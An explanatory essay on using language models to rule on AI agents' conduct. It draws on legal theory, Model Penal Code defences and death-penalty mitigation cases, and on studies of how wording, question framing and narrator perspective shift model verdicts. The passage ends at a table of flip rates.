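# Legitimate Context and Manipulative Framing When Language Models Judge AI Agents' Conduct

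## How a language model rules on an agent's conduct, and what it means to describe the act again

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or a company, and today it usually runs on a large language model. It may order stock, bargain with suppliers, edit files or call other firms' servers, and some of what it does may break a rule. One way to find out is to submit the case to a second language model, the *adjudicator*. Its verdict on one act under one stated rule is a *ruling*. Whoever submits the case is the *querying party*, who often has a stake in the answer.

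A language model may change its ruling when someone describes the act again. The change is an error if the new description only uses a harsher verb or comes from the other side of the dispute. It is right if the description adds a fact that matters under the rule. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both a new description is followed by a new verdict.

### Why agents might need a public adjudicator

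The most developed argument for such a body comes from a theory of human law. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) asks how a community could deter wrongdoing with no police or state, only ordinary members who can each refuse to deal with a wrongdoer. Its answer relies on what it calls a *classification institution*, a person or body that tells everyone which acts count as punishable. The institution needs no power to enforce anything. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court can fill the role.

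In the model behind this, from *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to gain by harming one of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for a period, and the seller is deterred only if both buyers refuse. Suppose cheating earns the seller 5, losing one buyer for a period costs 3, and losing both costs 6. Deterrence then depends on the buyer who wasn't harmed. She gives up a period's trade by joining in, so she will do so only if she expects the other buyer to refuse too.

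That expectation is hard to form because each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach. One considers a late delivery cheating, for example, and the other considers it normal. A public classification avoids this problem because both buyers consult the same source, and each buyer and the seller know that they do. The classification must still match each buyer's own sense of wrong often enough that she prefers the arrangement to no order at all.

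Hadfield and Weingast derive a list of attributes that the institution needs to sustain this arrangement, and two of them bear directly on re-described acts. The first is impersonal reasoning, which means that a given set of facts receives the same classification whoever applies the system. An adjudicator whose verdict follows the choice of verb fails this requirement. The second is an open process. No institution can publish rules for every circumstance in advance, so a party who knows something the institution does not must have a chance to present evidence and argue from it. An adjudicator that ignores new evidence denies them that chance. The classifications can also contain little noise, because a buyer has to predict them, predict that the others will predict the same, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast list erratic classification, whether it comes from noise or from bribery, among the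 conditions under which a legal order may be impossible to sustain.

AI agents could enforce rules on one another much as the buyers do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sketches a system in which agents must refuse service to a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. To do this, they would need *normative competence*, the ability to work out which norms a group actually enforces and act accordingly. If agents were very good at this, they could perhaps learn the rules by watching who gets shunned, and a public adjudicator would be less urgent.

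Current evidence suggests that language model agents have limited ability to infer a group's unstated rules. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer agent in a debate with two established agents over hard exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only when the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." The experiment used 48 such rules. A newcomer that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Extra components designed to infer norms helped, though unevenly, and the agents that followed the rule best also tended to copy more of the group's irrelevant habits.

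These rules were arbitrary by design, and the sanction did not indicate what had gone wrong, so the result does not mean that models cannot detect ordinary norms, which they meet constantly in training. It does support stating rules and rulings explicitly. As Wynn and colleagues observe, an explicit norm would have reduced the task to following an instruction. Agents must also know whose statement counts. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated fruit-harvesting game with several rival institutions. Agents with a component for identifying which institution the group obeyed did so faster than agents without one.

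None of this shows that the institution should be a language model, since a human panel or a published list could also do the classifying. The reason to consider a model is mostly volume and speed. Agents act in seconds and across company borders, while Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer questions about agents' conduct slowly and after the fact, if at all.

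### What exists and what people have only proposed

Language models already make judgments on an enormous scale, mostly inside AI companies, where developers use them to score other models' answers. The January 2026 survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists providing reward signals for training and filtering synthetic data as typical uses. Nobody outside the company has to accept these judgments.

AI has a much smaller role in actual dispute resolution. The American Arbitration Association's international arm has launched an AI arbitrator, which Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes as a tool for two-party, documents-only construction cases. It is unclear whether awards of this kind would be enforceable. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports doubts that US law would require enforcement of an award that no human signed off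 on.

Institutions for resolving disputes between agents are very new. On July 10, 2026, a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for resolving disagreements between agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The American Arbitration Association and the firm Integra Ledger have launched a protocol for agents' contracts. They argue, in The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*, that a deal between two agents today typically lacks verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear path to recourse. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the description is plausible. These launches don't by themselves establish a body of rulings that agents rely on.

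Much of the rest has only been proposed. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a declared manifest of what agents may not do, with mechanisms to detect violations and fixed sanctions for them. Blycha and colleagues propose a checkpoint, in a deterministic layer outside the agent's model, that would allow each legally significant act, deny it or escalate it to a human. So even people who want machine-speed rulings don't all agree that a language model should make them. A deterministic check works well for a cap on payments but badly for an exception for "necessity". A language model looks most useful for rules with exceptions of that sort, but it is also hardest to trust with them.

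There is some evidence that models can make such rulings. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared models' verdicts with past outcomes from UMA, the system that settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Advanced models with controlled access to public information gave stable answers that agreed closely with those outcomes. This is encouraging, but UMA may itself have been wrong. Disputed bets are also usually about whether some event happened, which is easier to judge than whether an agent was allowed to do what it did.

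### One ruling, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's purchasing agent opens a price file on a supplier's server, and the supplier takes the matter to an adjudicator.

The first part of a ruling is a stated rule, here that an agent may not use another party's data without authorisation unless doing so is necessary to prevent greater harm.

Next comes an account of the act. The supplier is the querying party, so the supplier writes it: at 14:10 on March 3 the retailer's purchasing agent opened the price file on the supplier's server and read the current wholesale prices. Somebody with money at stake will usually be the author at this point. One draft procedure for agents' disputes, IETF's *ADRP* (2026), makes this explicit: agents may flag a dispute, but only their principals, the people or firms they act for, may file one. (It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that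 anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body.)

The adjudicator then reads the account for the facts the rule depends on. The agent used data that belonged to someone else, but the account has no information on whether the agent had authorisation or whether the access was necessary to prevent greater harm. The rule as stated does not cover missing information, so the adjudicator has to adopt some default. Suppose it expects the agent's side to show permission or necessity. It then finds neither in the account.

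Last comes the verdict: forbidden.

This sequence is an analyst's reconstruction. A language model takes in the whole prompt at once, including its tone, and generates text that ends in a verdict. It may write out its reasons in the order above, but nothing in how it is built keeps its choice of verb independent of its conclusion.

The adjudicator also has not seen the server, only a sentence about it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes plain language-model judges as passive observers that assess text by its linguistic patterns, without verification. Newer judges can use tools to fetch outside evidence, which should help, but a November survey of the same name, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measured agreement with human preferences, so we can infer little from them about how reliably such a judge finds the right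 evidence. The evidence a tool returns is also generally just another account. A server log can show that a system let an agent in, but it cannot by itself show that the person who granted access had the right to do so. Blycha and colleagues make the same distinction between technical authorisation and legal authority.

### The ruling as a function of the facts

A *re-description* is a second account of the same act. It may change the wording, the facts given, or both. To say which of these changes ought to matter, one needs the notion of a *material fact*: a fact that the applicable rule makes relevant to the ruling. Under the price-file rule, authorisation is material and the colour of the server rack is not. Materiality belongs to the rule and not to the act alone. If the rule had no exception for preventing harm, the agent's reason for opening the file would be immaterial however admirable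 it was. (Legal systems have elaborate doctrines about when intent and justification count.)

A *wording-only change* describes the act again without changing any material fact or the evidence for it. A *material change* adds, removes or alters a material fact. The first definition includes evidence because an adjudicator can rule on facts only as somebody has established them.

With these terms the ideal ruling fits on one line:

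R(d) = r(m(d))

Here d is the description, and m(d) is the set of material facts in it, each with the evidence the description supplies. The rule r takes such a set and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". The ruling should depend only on m(d), and not on anything else in d, such as its tone, order, length or the name of the sender. The formula expresses Hadfield and Weingast's impersonal reasoning in symbols. It also reflects their open process, because m has to include whatever material evidence a party brings.

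Now let A(d) stand for the ruling that an actual adjudicator gives, and take two descriptions of one act, d1 and d2.

If m(d1) = m(d2), then r receives the same input in both cases and returns the same output, so R(d1) = R(d2). If an adjudicator's rulings A(d1) and A(d2) still differ, it has made a *spurious change*, meaning that its ruling changed when only the wording did.

Even if m(d1) and m(d2) differ, the ruling may not need to change, because many different sets of facts lead to the same verdict. For example, a second unauthorised visit to the file would not make the first any less forbidden. But if r(m(d1)) and r(m(d2)) differ, the ruling should reverse. If A(d1) = A(d2) in that case, the adjudicator has made a *missed change*, meaning that it kept its ruling after a material change that should have reversed it.

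Each error guarantees that at least one of the two rulings is wrong. Spurious changes are much easier to measure, because one only needs to know that the material facts and the evidence stayed the same, not whether the act was permitted. To detect a missed change, one must already know what the rule requires in both versions. An adjudicator can avoid both errors on a given pair and still get both rulings wrong, for instance by ruling "permitted" on two accounts of an act that was plainly forbidden.

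Spurious changes resemble what psychologists call a *framing effect*, a shift in judgment caused by how a case is presented when its facts are the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. Participants imagined a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, which is the same outcome as saving 200. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

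These answers violate *description invariance*, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a case receive the same judgment. This requirement is the first half of the argument above, the step from m(d1) = m(d2) to R(d1) = R(d2). Researchers have since measured framing effects in language models too. We can check the equivalence in the disease problem by subtraction, but in a dispute about conduct, somebody has to argue that two accounts are equivalent, and the parties may well disagree.

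### Six versions of the price-file case

Suppose the adjudicator receives the price-file case in each of the following forms, one at a time and with no memory of the others.

1. The bare act. The supplier writes: "At 14:10 on March 3 the retailer's purchasing agent opened the price file on the supplier's server and read the current wholesale prices."
2. Loaded verbs. The supplier sends the same sentence with "raided" in place of "opened". In a twin of this version the verb is "consulted".
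3. The other side's telling. The retailer puts the case: "Our purchasing agent opened the price file on the supplier's server at 14:10 on March 3 and read the current wholesale prices."
4. The access log. With the bare account comes an entry from the supplier's own server. It shows that on March 1 the supplier's administrator gave the retailer's agent read access to that file, and that nobody had withdrawn it by March 3.
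5. The safety recall. With the bare account come a manufacturer's notice, sent at 14:02, recalling a space heater that had caught fire, and the agent's task record, which shows it checking lot numbers in the price file against the notice so that the retailer could stop selling the affected heaters. The file was the only list of lot numbers within the retailer's reach that afternoon.
6. The bare claim of good purpose. The retailer adds one sentence to the account, "The agent did this to protect customers," and attaches nothing.

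The rule is the same in all six, and so is what the agent did on the server at 14:10.

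## What law treats as relevant to a ruling

In two of the six versions of the price-file case, the adjudicator learns either that the supplier had given the agent access or that the agent needed the file to stop the sale of dangerous heaters. Either fact may clear the agent. Criminal courts regularly hear such claims, and some legislatures have specified in detail which ones count.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft criminal code for American states, is a good system to examine. The institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, adopted the text in 1962 and later published it with explanatory notes. The Code has no force until a state enacts it, but many states have borrowed from it. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviewed the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions show its influence. The drafters had human defendants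 in mind, and whether an AI agent can have the mental states they describe is a separate problem.

An offence under the Code consists of elements, which may be conduct, surrounding circumstances or results. An element is "material" if it relates to the harm the law is meant to prevent, or to a justification or excuse. Jurisdiction, for instance, is not material. The prosecution must normally prove some level of fault for each material element.

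### One death and four levels of fault

Suppose that a car hits a man on a crossing at 40 miles an hour and kills him. A camera across the street would record the same few seconds in all five of these cases:

| The driver's state of mind | Level of fault | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to kill him. | Purpose | Murder |
| She was fleeing a robbery and was practically certain that she would kill him, though she would have preferred an empty road. | Knowledge | Murder |
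| She was reading her phone, realised that she might kill someone and carried on. | Recklessness | Manslaughter |
| She was reading her phone, and the danger never occurred to her, though it should have. | Negligence | Negligent homicide |
| She was driving carefully when her brakes failed without warning. | None | No criminal homicide |

The Model Penal Code defines these levels by what the driver wanted, knew or noticed. She acts purposely if the death is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is aware that it is practically certain to follow. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A reckless killing is also murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Negligence involves the same kind of risk and a gross departure from reasonable care, but she need not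 have noticed the risk. So in the two cases with the phone, the added fact that she realised she might kill someone turns negligent homicide into manslaughter.

That fact matters because a criminal conviction condemns a person and doesn't only record what happened. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the four levels from most to least culpable because hurting someone purposely is worse than doing it recklessly or negligently.

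A less culpable state of mind doesn't always change the verdict. This killing is murder whether the driver intended the death or only knew it would happen. But the difference matters for accomplices, because under the Code someone who helps with a crime is an accomplice only if their purpose is to promote or facilitate it. A shopkeeper who sells a burglar a ladder, knowing it will be used in a burglary but not caring whether the burglary succeeds, lacks that purpose and so isn't an accomplice.

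Some facts about a person's state of mind don't count. If the driver had got herself too drunk to notice a risk she would have noticed sober, the Code treats her unawareness as "immaterial" to recklessness. People also can't avoid being treated as knowing something by refusing to look. A courier who is aware of a high probability that his parcel contains drugs counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't.

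### One broken window

The other grounds are easier to compare using a smaller act. A woman smashes the side window of a parked car, and a rule forbids damaging another person's property. The rule does not mention fault, so the Code's default applies. Open Casebook's *MPC rules of construction* summarises that default as using recklessness when the statute is silent. On these facts alone she is guilty, because she broke the glass deliberately, which meets that standard.

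*Mistake of fact.* Suppose she also believed the car was her own. It was the same model and colour, and she thought she had locked her keys inside. Section 2.04 makes a mistake a defence if it negates the state of mind that an element requires. Here the element is that the property belongs to another person, and she neither knew that nor consciously ignored a risk of it. Even a careless mistake clears her, because carelessness falls short of recklessness, though it would not clear her under a rule that required only negligence. If she had seen a stranger's coat on the back seat and carried on, she would probably be reckless and the defence would fail.

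If she had instead known whose car it was but believed that the law let her break the window, her ignorance of the law would generally be no defence under the Model Penal Code. The Code makes a narrow exception for someone who reasonably relies on an official statement that later proves wrong, such as a court decision or a grant of permission, but the defendant must prove that the exception applies.

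*Consent.* Suppose instead that she knew the car was her neighbour's, and the neighbour had phoned and asked her to break the window. Section 2.11 makes consent a defence if it negates an element of the offence or removes the harm that the law was meant to prevent. Here it removes that harm, because a rule against damaging other people's property protects owners from damage they don't want. Consent has no effect if it was obtained by force or by the relevant kind of deception, or if it came from someone unable to judge what he was agreeing to. The Code is much stricter about bodily injury, and consent to a serious injury, such as a fractured skull, is usually no defence outside lawful sport and a few other cases.

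*Choice of evils.* She cannot claim mistake or consent if she knew the car belonged to a stranger who had not agreed to anything. But suppose a small child was trapped inside on a hot afternoon and nobody nearby had the keys. Under section 3.02, conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm is justifiable if that harm is greater than the one the law seeks to prevent, so the child's danger changes the result. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already decided how to resolve the conflict between those harms.

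Carolina Academic Press' *§ 22.05 Model Penal Code* (2022) explains that the judge or jury, not the rescuer, determines which harm is the lesser one. Someone who smashes the window to stop a car alarm, because she sincerely values her sleep above other people's property, cannot use this defence. The actor's part in causing the emergency also matters. If the rescuer had recklessly left the child in the car herself, she would lose this defence to any offence for which recklessness is enough.

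Choice of evils is an *affirmative defence*, which under the Code means that the prosecution need not disprove it until there is some evidence for it. Once there is, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An adjudicator could likewise set necessity aside when an account of the price-file case doesn't mention it.

*Duress.* Suppose there was no child, but a man with a gun threatened to shoot her unless she broke the window. Section 2.09 provides a defence if someone coerced the actor by using or threatening unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist," so unusual timidity is not enough. Someone who recklessly put himself where such threats were likely, for example by joining a violent gang, loses the defence.

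Even under this threat, she makes a choice. *The Necessity Defense*, a law-review article, draws on an old comparison between a sailor who leaves his ship because of a storm and one whom the storm throws off the deck. Only the first sailor has acted. Likewise, if the gunman had thrown her through the window, she would have no voluntary act to defend.

### Justification and excuse

The woman with the gun at her back could also plead choice of evils, since her death would be a worse harm than a broken window. The two defences could give different results if the man threatened to kill her unless she planted a bomb that would kill ten people. Choice of evils would fail, because ten deaths outweigh one. Duress might still succeed, if the jury concluded that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in.

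If it does succeed, that does not make planting the bomb acceptable. The law distinguishes a *justification*, which makes an act that normally breaks a rule right or permitted, from an *excuse*, which leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the actor's blame. Noti (2018) contrasts self-defence, a claim that the violent act was not wrong in the circumstances, with insanity, where the defendant generally claims not to be culpable because he could not choose between right and wrong. According to Noti, duress may combine justification and excuse. Textbooks generally class it as an excuse, and the treatise section *§ 23.08 Model Penal Code* quotes a rationale consistent with this, that it would be hypocritical to hold people to a standard that judges aren't prepared to say they could meet themselves.

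The difference matters more to an adjudicator that rules on acts than to a criminal defendant, who is acquitted under either defence. Saving the child makes breaking the window permitted, so learning about the child should reverse a ruling of "forbidden". Learning about the threat behind the bomb should leave the bombing forbidden and change only what happens to the person who planted it. Other people need to know which defence applied, because they may copy the woman who rescued the child but should not take the bomb case as permission.

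Mistake and consent don't fit well as either justifications or excuses, because when they negate an element of the offence, no offence has occurred. The line between justification and excuse is also less clear in the Code than in theory. Section 3.02 depends on what the actor *believes* is necessary, so a woman who breaks a window to rescue what turns out to be a doll can still claim a justification, though many people would call that an excuse. The owner may still be able to make her pay for the glass, because Section 3.01 preserves civil remedies.

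### Motive, character and rules that ignore fault

The law separates intent, which is what a person aims to do, from motive, which is why they aim to do it, though the two words are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. A son who smothers his dying father to end his pain and a son who does it for the inheritance both have their father's death as their conscious object. Under the Code's definitions both have committed murder, unless one of them acted under an extreme emotional disturbance with a reasonable explanation, which would reduce his crime to manslaughter.

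A defendant's motives can matter at sentencing. The Model Penal Code's death penalty provisions treat killing for financial gain as an aggravating circumstance, and a killer's belief that he had a moral justification as a mitigating one. The American Law Institute, which wrote the code, took no position on whether to keep the death penalty and intended these provisions for states that kept it.

Motive also affects guilt under a few rules. The definition of recklessness refers to the "nature and purpose" of the conduct, so a street racer may be reckless when an ambulance driver taking the same risk at the same speed is not. Choice of evils depends on what the actor was trying to avoid, but good intentions alone don't satisfy section 3.02. The comparison of harms must also favor the actor's choice. In the price-file case, the retailer says only that the agent acted "to protect customers", which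 gives a motive but no way to compare the harms.

Character is treated similarly. The rule about the window concerns damage, ownership and fault, not a long record of vandalism. American evidence rules also generally bar using a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it. Even the Code's test for entrapment, the defence that the police induced the crime, does not depend on the particular defendant's character, according to the American Law Institute's notes. The court considers whether the police made certain false statements or used methods likely to tempt people who weren't already ready to offend.

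Some rules make the actor's state of mind irrelevant. Suppose a town fines any shop that sells milk warmer than 5 degrees. A grocer sells some at 9 degrees because his thermometer, which he had no reason to doubt, showed 3. His reliance on the thermometer would clear him if the offence required negligence, but it is no defence if the offence is one of *strict liability*, which requires no fault.

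The Code allows strict liability mainly for minor offences it calls violations, which carry no penalty heavier than a fine or similar civil sanction. In its notes, the American Law Institute defends this by arguing that a violation carries none of the condemnation of a criminal conviction, so a state may use it for regulation without proving fault. The New Hampshire General Court's statute *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise allows a person to be found guilty of a violation whatever his state of mind.

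An adjudicator that ruled against the grocer and then heard about the thermometer should therefore keep its ruling. Reversing it would be a spurious change, even though the fact is new, true and favourable to him. His state of mind could become relevant again if the town brought a different charge. Under the Code, prosecutors can charge a strict-liability offence from outside the criminal code as a culpable one, which makes it a crime. They must then prove at least negligence, so the thermometer could decide the case.

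### Mitigation and sympathy in the death-penalty cases

Much more is relevant at sentencing than at trial, because guilt is settled and the remaining question is what the defendant deserves. American courts have argued over how much more is relevant when a jury or judge must choose between death and prison.

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside death sentences that juries had imposed with no standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder. The Court reviewed that law in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Four men had robbed a convenience store, and one of them shot the cashier. The prosecution said the gunman was Luby Waxton. James Woodson, who had been drinking heavily, came along after Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him, and he stayed in the car as a lookout. Woodson maintained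 that Waxton had coerced him and that he was innocent. The jury convicted both men, and the statute required that both be sentenced to death.

Five justices voted to set the sentences aside. Two of them opposed the death penalty in all circumstances. The other three, Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens, relied partly on the fact that states had been abandoning automatic death sentences since 1838. They also doubted that a mandatory statute stops jurors from considering circumstances, because jurors who think death too harsh refuse to convict. In the District of Columbia, which had a mandatory death sentence until 1962, juries returned first-degree convictions in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960. The three justices thought North Carolina had "papered over" the jury's discretion, which survived without any standards and could not be reviewed.

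Their last and broadest reason was that a mandatory sentence treats everyone convicted of an offence as part of "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They concluded that, because death is final in a way that no prison term is, the Constitution requires the sentencer to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence.

Justice Rehnquist disputed all of this in his dissent. He said refusals to convict are weak evidence of what society thinks, because a single juror can block a unanimous verdict. The finality of death is a reason to take special care over the facts, he argued, but nobody disputed that the trial had been fair. He added that Georgia's juries, under a system the Court upheld the same day, could spare a defendant without stating a reason. If the problem in Furman was arbitrariness, individual sentencing seemed as likely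 to restore it as to cure it. This objection is serious, because a sentencer who may consider everything can find a reason for almost any result. The three justices answered that states can provide standards and appeal courts can review the sentences, but that only partly meets the objection.

Ohio took a middle course, allowing judges to spare a convicted murderer only if they found one of three facts: that the victim had induced or facilitated the crime, that the offender had probably acted only because of duress, coercion or strong provocation, or that the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the death sentence imposed under this law on Sandra Lockett, who was 21. The main prosecution witness said she guided the others to a pawnshop and waited outside during the robbery. Nobody had planned to kill the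 pawnbroker, who died when he grabbed the gun and it went off. A psychologist thought her prospects of rehabilitation were good. The trial judge found that neither psychosis nor mental deficiency explained the crime, and said he had "no alternative" but to sentence her to death.

The Court upheld Lockett's conviction but reversed her sentence. Four justices concluded that in nearly all capital cases the sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. Lockett's limited role in the killing could not by itself defeat the murder charge, because Ohio law treated a person who purposely helped with a crime as no less guilty than the one who carried it out. But the judge had to be able to consider that role when choosing her sentence.

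It is often hard to hear evidence of this kind without feeling sympathy for the defendant. This was the problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Brown* (1987). Albert Brown had raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl. At sentencing, according to the oral argument, he offered evidence of sexual dysfunction and of remorse for an earlier rape, as well as evidence from his family. He also asked the jury for mercy. The trial judge told the jurors to weigh the aggravating and mitigating circumstances but warned them against "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling", and they chose the death penalty.

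California's highest court reversed the sentence because it feared the warning would make jurors ignore the testimony in Brown's favour (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The state replied that the warning only told jurors to set emotional reactions aside. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state by five votes to four.

Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the majority opinion, had already outlined the argument in 1986, when he considered the case alone at a preliminary stage for the U.S. Supreme Court. He wrote that by warning against *mere* sentiment and conjecture, the instruction directed the jury to the evidence and to reasonable inferences from it, and did not tell the jury to disregard any relevant evidence. In the majority's view, a sensible juror would understand "mere sympathy" as sympathy with no basis in the evidence. O'Connor (1987), in *California v. Brown*, agreed and explained that a defendant's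 background is relevant because a person whose crime stems from a deprived upbringing or from mental problems may be less culpable than someone without them. She wrote that a sentence should be a reasoned moral response to such facts.

The dissenters did not believe jurors would draw this line. The instruction listed sympathy with prejudice and conjecture, and Justice Brennan argued that jurors would take it to rule out all sympathy, even sympathy aroused by the evidence itself. That reading would defeat *Lockett* in practice, because much mitigating evidence persuades by making jurors see the defendant as a person they can pity. A juror who tries to suppress the pity may discount the evidence too.

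The objection is plausible as a prediction about jurors, and the majority answered it with little beyond its own reading of the word "mere." But it applies more to the wording of the instruction than to the distinction behind it. One juror might vote for life because the defendant's father beat him throughout his childhood, and another because the defendant looks like her son. Both may feel equally sorry for him, but only the first has responded to something that *Lockett* makes relevant. Even the beatings would be irrelevant to whether he committed the murder.

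### Where relevance comes from

Rules can be vague about which facts count. The words "necessary" and "unjustifiable" leave much to judgment, and section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code leaves even more. It requires a court to dismiss a prosecution if extenuating facts take the case outside anything the legislature could reasonably have had in mind. A judge who dismisses a case on this ground must file a written statement of reasons, which at least forces her to connect those facts to the purpose of the rule.

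A fact's emotional force is a poor guide to whether it has that connection. If the retailer told the price-file adjudicator that the agent's developer was a two-person firm that would go bankrupt after an adverse ruling, this would be moving but immaterial under the rule on authorisation and necessity. The dull entry in the supplier's access log could reverse the ruling, unless another line showed that the supplier had withdrawn the access on March 2.

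## How wording, narrator and asker change a model's ruling

An adjudicator should rule the same way on the bare price-file account, the version that says "raided" instead of "opened", and the retailer's own version. Researchers test whether language models do this by having them judge a case twice, changing something that shouldn't matter before the second judgment.

The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of paired cases in which the ruling differs between the two descriptions. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model may also change its ruling when it judges the same description twice. The flip rate from these repeated judgments is the *noise floor*, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that the new wording had an effect.

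The experiments mostly use moral dilemmas, private quarrels and online text, and rarely give the model a written rule. Their percentages may not carry over to a model that applies a written rule, but the same influences can probably still change its verdicts.

### Asking whether an act was permitted or forbidden

A model should give opposite answers to "Was the access permitted?" and "Was the access forbidden?" Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of opposite questions like these in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment was toxic, and its partner asked whether the same comment was non-toxic. Other pairs asked about the truth of an answer, the grammar of a sentence, and whether a chatbot's reply gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. A model contradicted itself if it answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both.

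Every model did so on some pairs. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, averaging 5.7 percent over the four tasks, followed by GPT-5 at 5.8. The largest open models were at 7 to 8 percent, and a few of the smallest exceeded 50 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Llama models leaned slightly towards "yes" and OpenAI's slightly towards "no".

GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7 percent of pairs in the task about prohibited help, the one closest to a ruling on conduct, compared with 2.1 percent in the toxicity task. The main results include no noise floor, but the researchers minimized randomness wherever a model allowed it, so noise might explain the 2.1 percent but is a poor explanation for the 10.7 percent.

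A yes-or-no question also has to name one of the possible verdicts, and models seem more likely to choose the verdict that is named. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on legal, financial and medical cases. With neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90 percent when the question named the correct option, and fell for seven of the nine models when it named a wrong one.

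In yes-or-no form, no model answered every variant of even a single case correctly. That standard is hard to meet even for an accurate model, because each case had at least 54 variants. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with its errors falling at random, would answer every variant correctly in only about 6 percent of cases. The models tested averaged 52 to 61 percent, not far above guessing, and could not write out their reasoning. The multiple-choice result is better evidence that the question itself affects the answers.

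### What a "yes" is made of

Some of these contradictions may have little to do with the merits of the case. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that answering "yes" simultaneously endorses a proposition, uses a particular word, and picks the option in a particular position. A model biased toward the word or the position will contradict itself even if its judgment of the case stays the same.

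Huang separated the three using 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and about 1.35 million trials. Take one course of action in one dilemma. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses it when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" is ("Do you oppose?"). The bias is

d = p₊ − p₋

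which is zero for a model that treats the two questions as opposites. Huang measured d once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first, and then split it:

position pull = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

word pull = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest bias. With "yes" first, its d was −0.91 on a scale that ends at −1, so it answered "no" to almost everything. The position pull accounted for −0.21 of this and the word pull for −0.70, though the exact size of the bias is uncertain because Huang could not decode all of the model's answers. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. Any remaining pull towards affirming or rejecting the proposition was indistinguishable from zero. The apparent change in the model's moral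 judgment was therefore an artefact of the wording and order of the answer options.

That explanation fails for several of the newest models. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a d of −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary flipped-question test. But with neutral labels it showed a pull of +0.42 towards whichever verdict affirmed the proposition, and the pull persisted when Huang used other sets of labels. In a yes-or-no question, a pull towards the word "no" could hide it. An adjudicator like this would be more likely to rule "forbidden" simply because someone had asked "Was this forbidden?", and balancing the words and their order would not reveal the problem.

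The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and almost vanished where it strongly favored one answer. This is a problem for dispute resolution, because the cases people dispute rarely have an obvious answer.

### Who tells the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, looked at the telling of the case and not only the question. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Four models judged each post, blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asking for more information. Another model then rewrote every post in 11 ways, which led to 129,156 further judgments. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

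Some rewrites made only surface edits, such as adding a remark about warm weather. Some changed the point of view, and others added a line meant to persuade.

| Model | Disagreement on unchanged text | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes | Flips after persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
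| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
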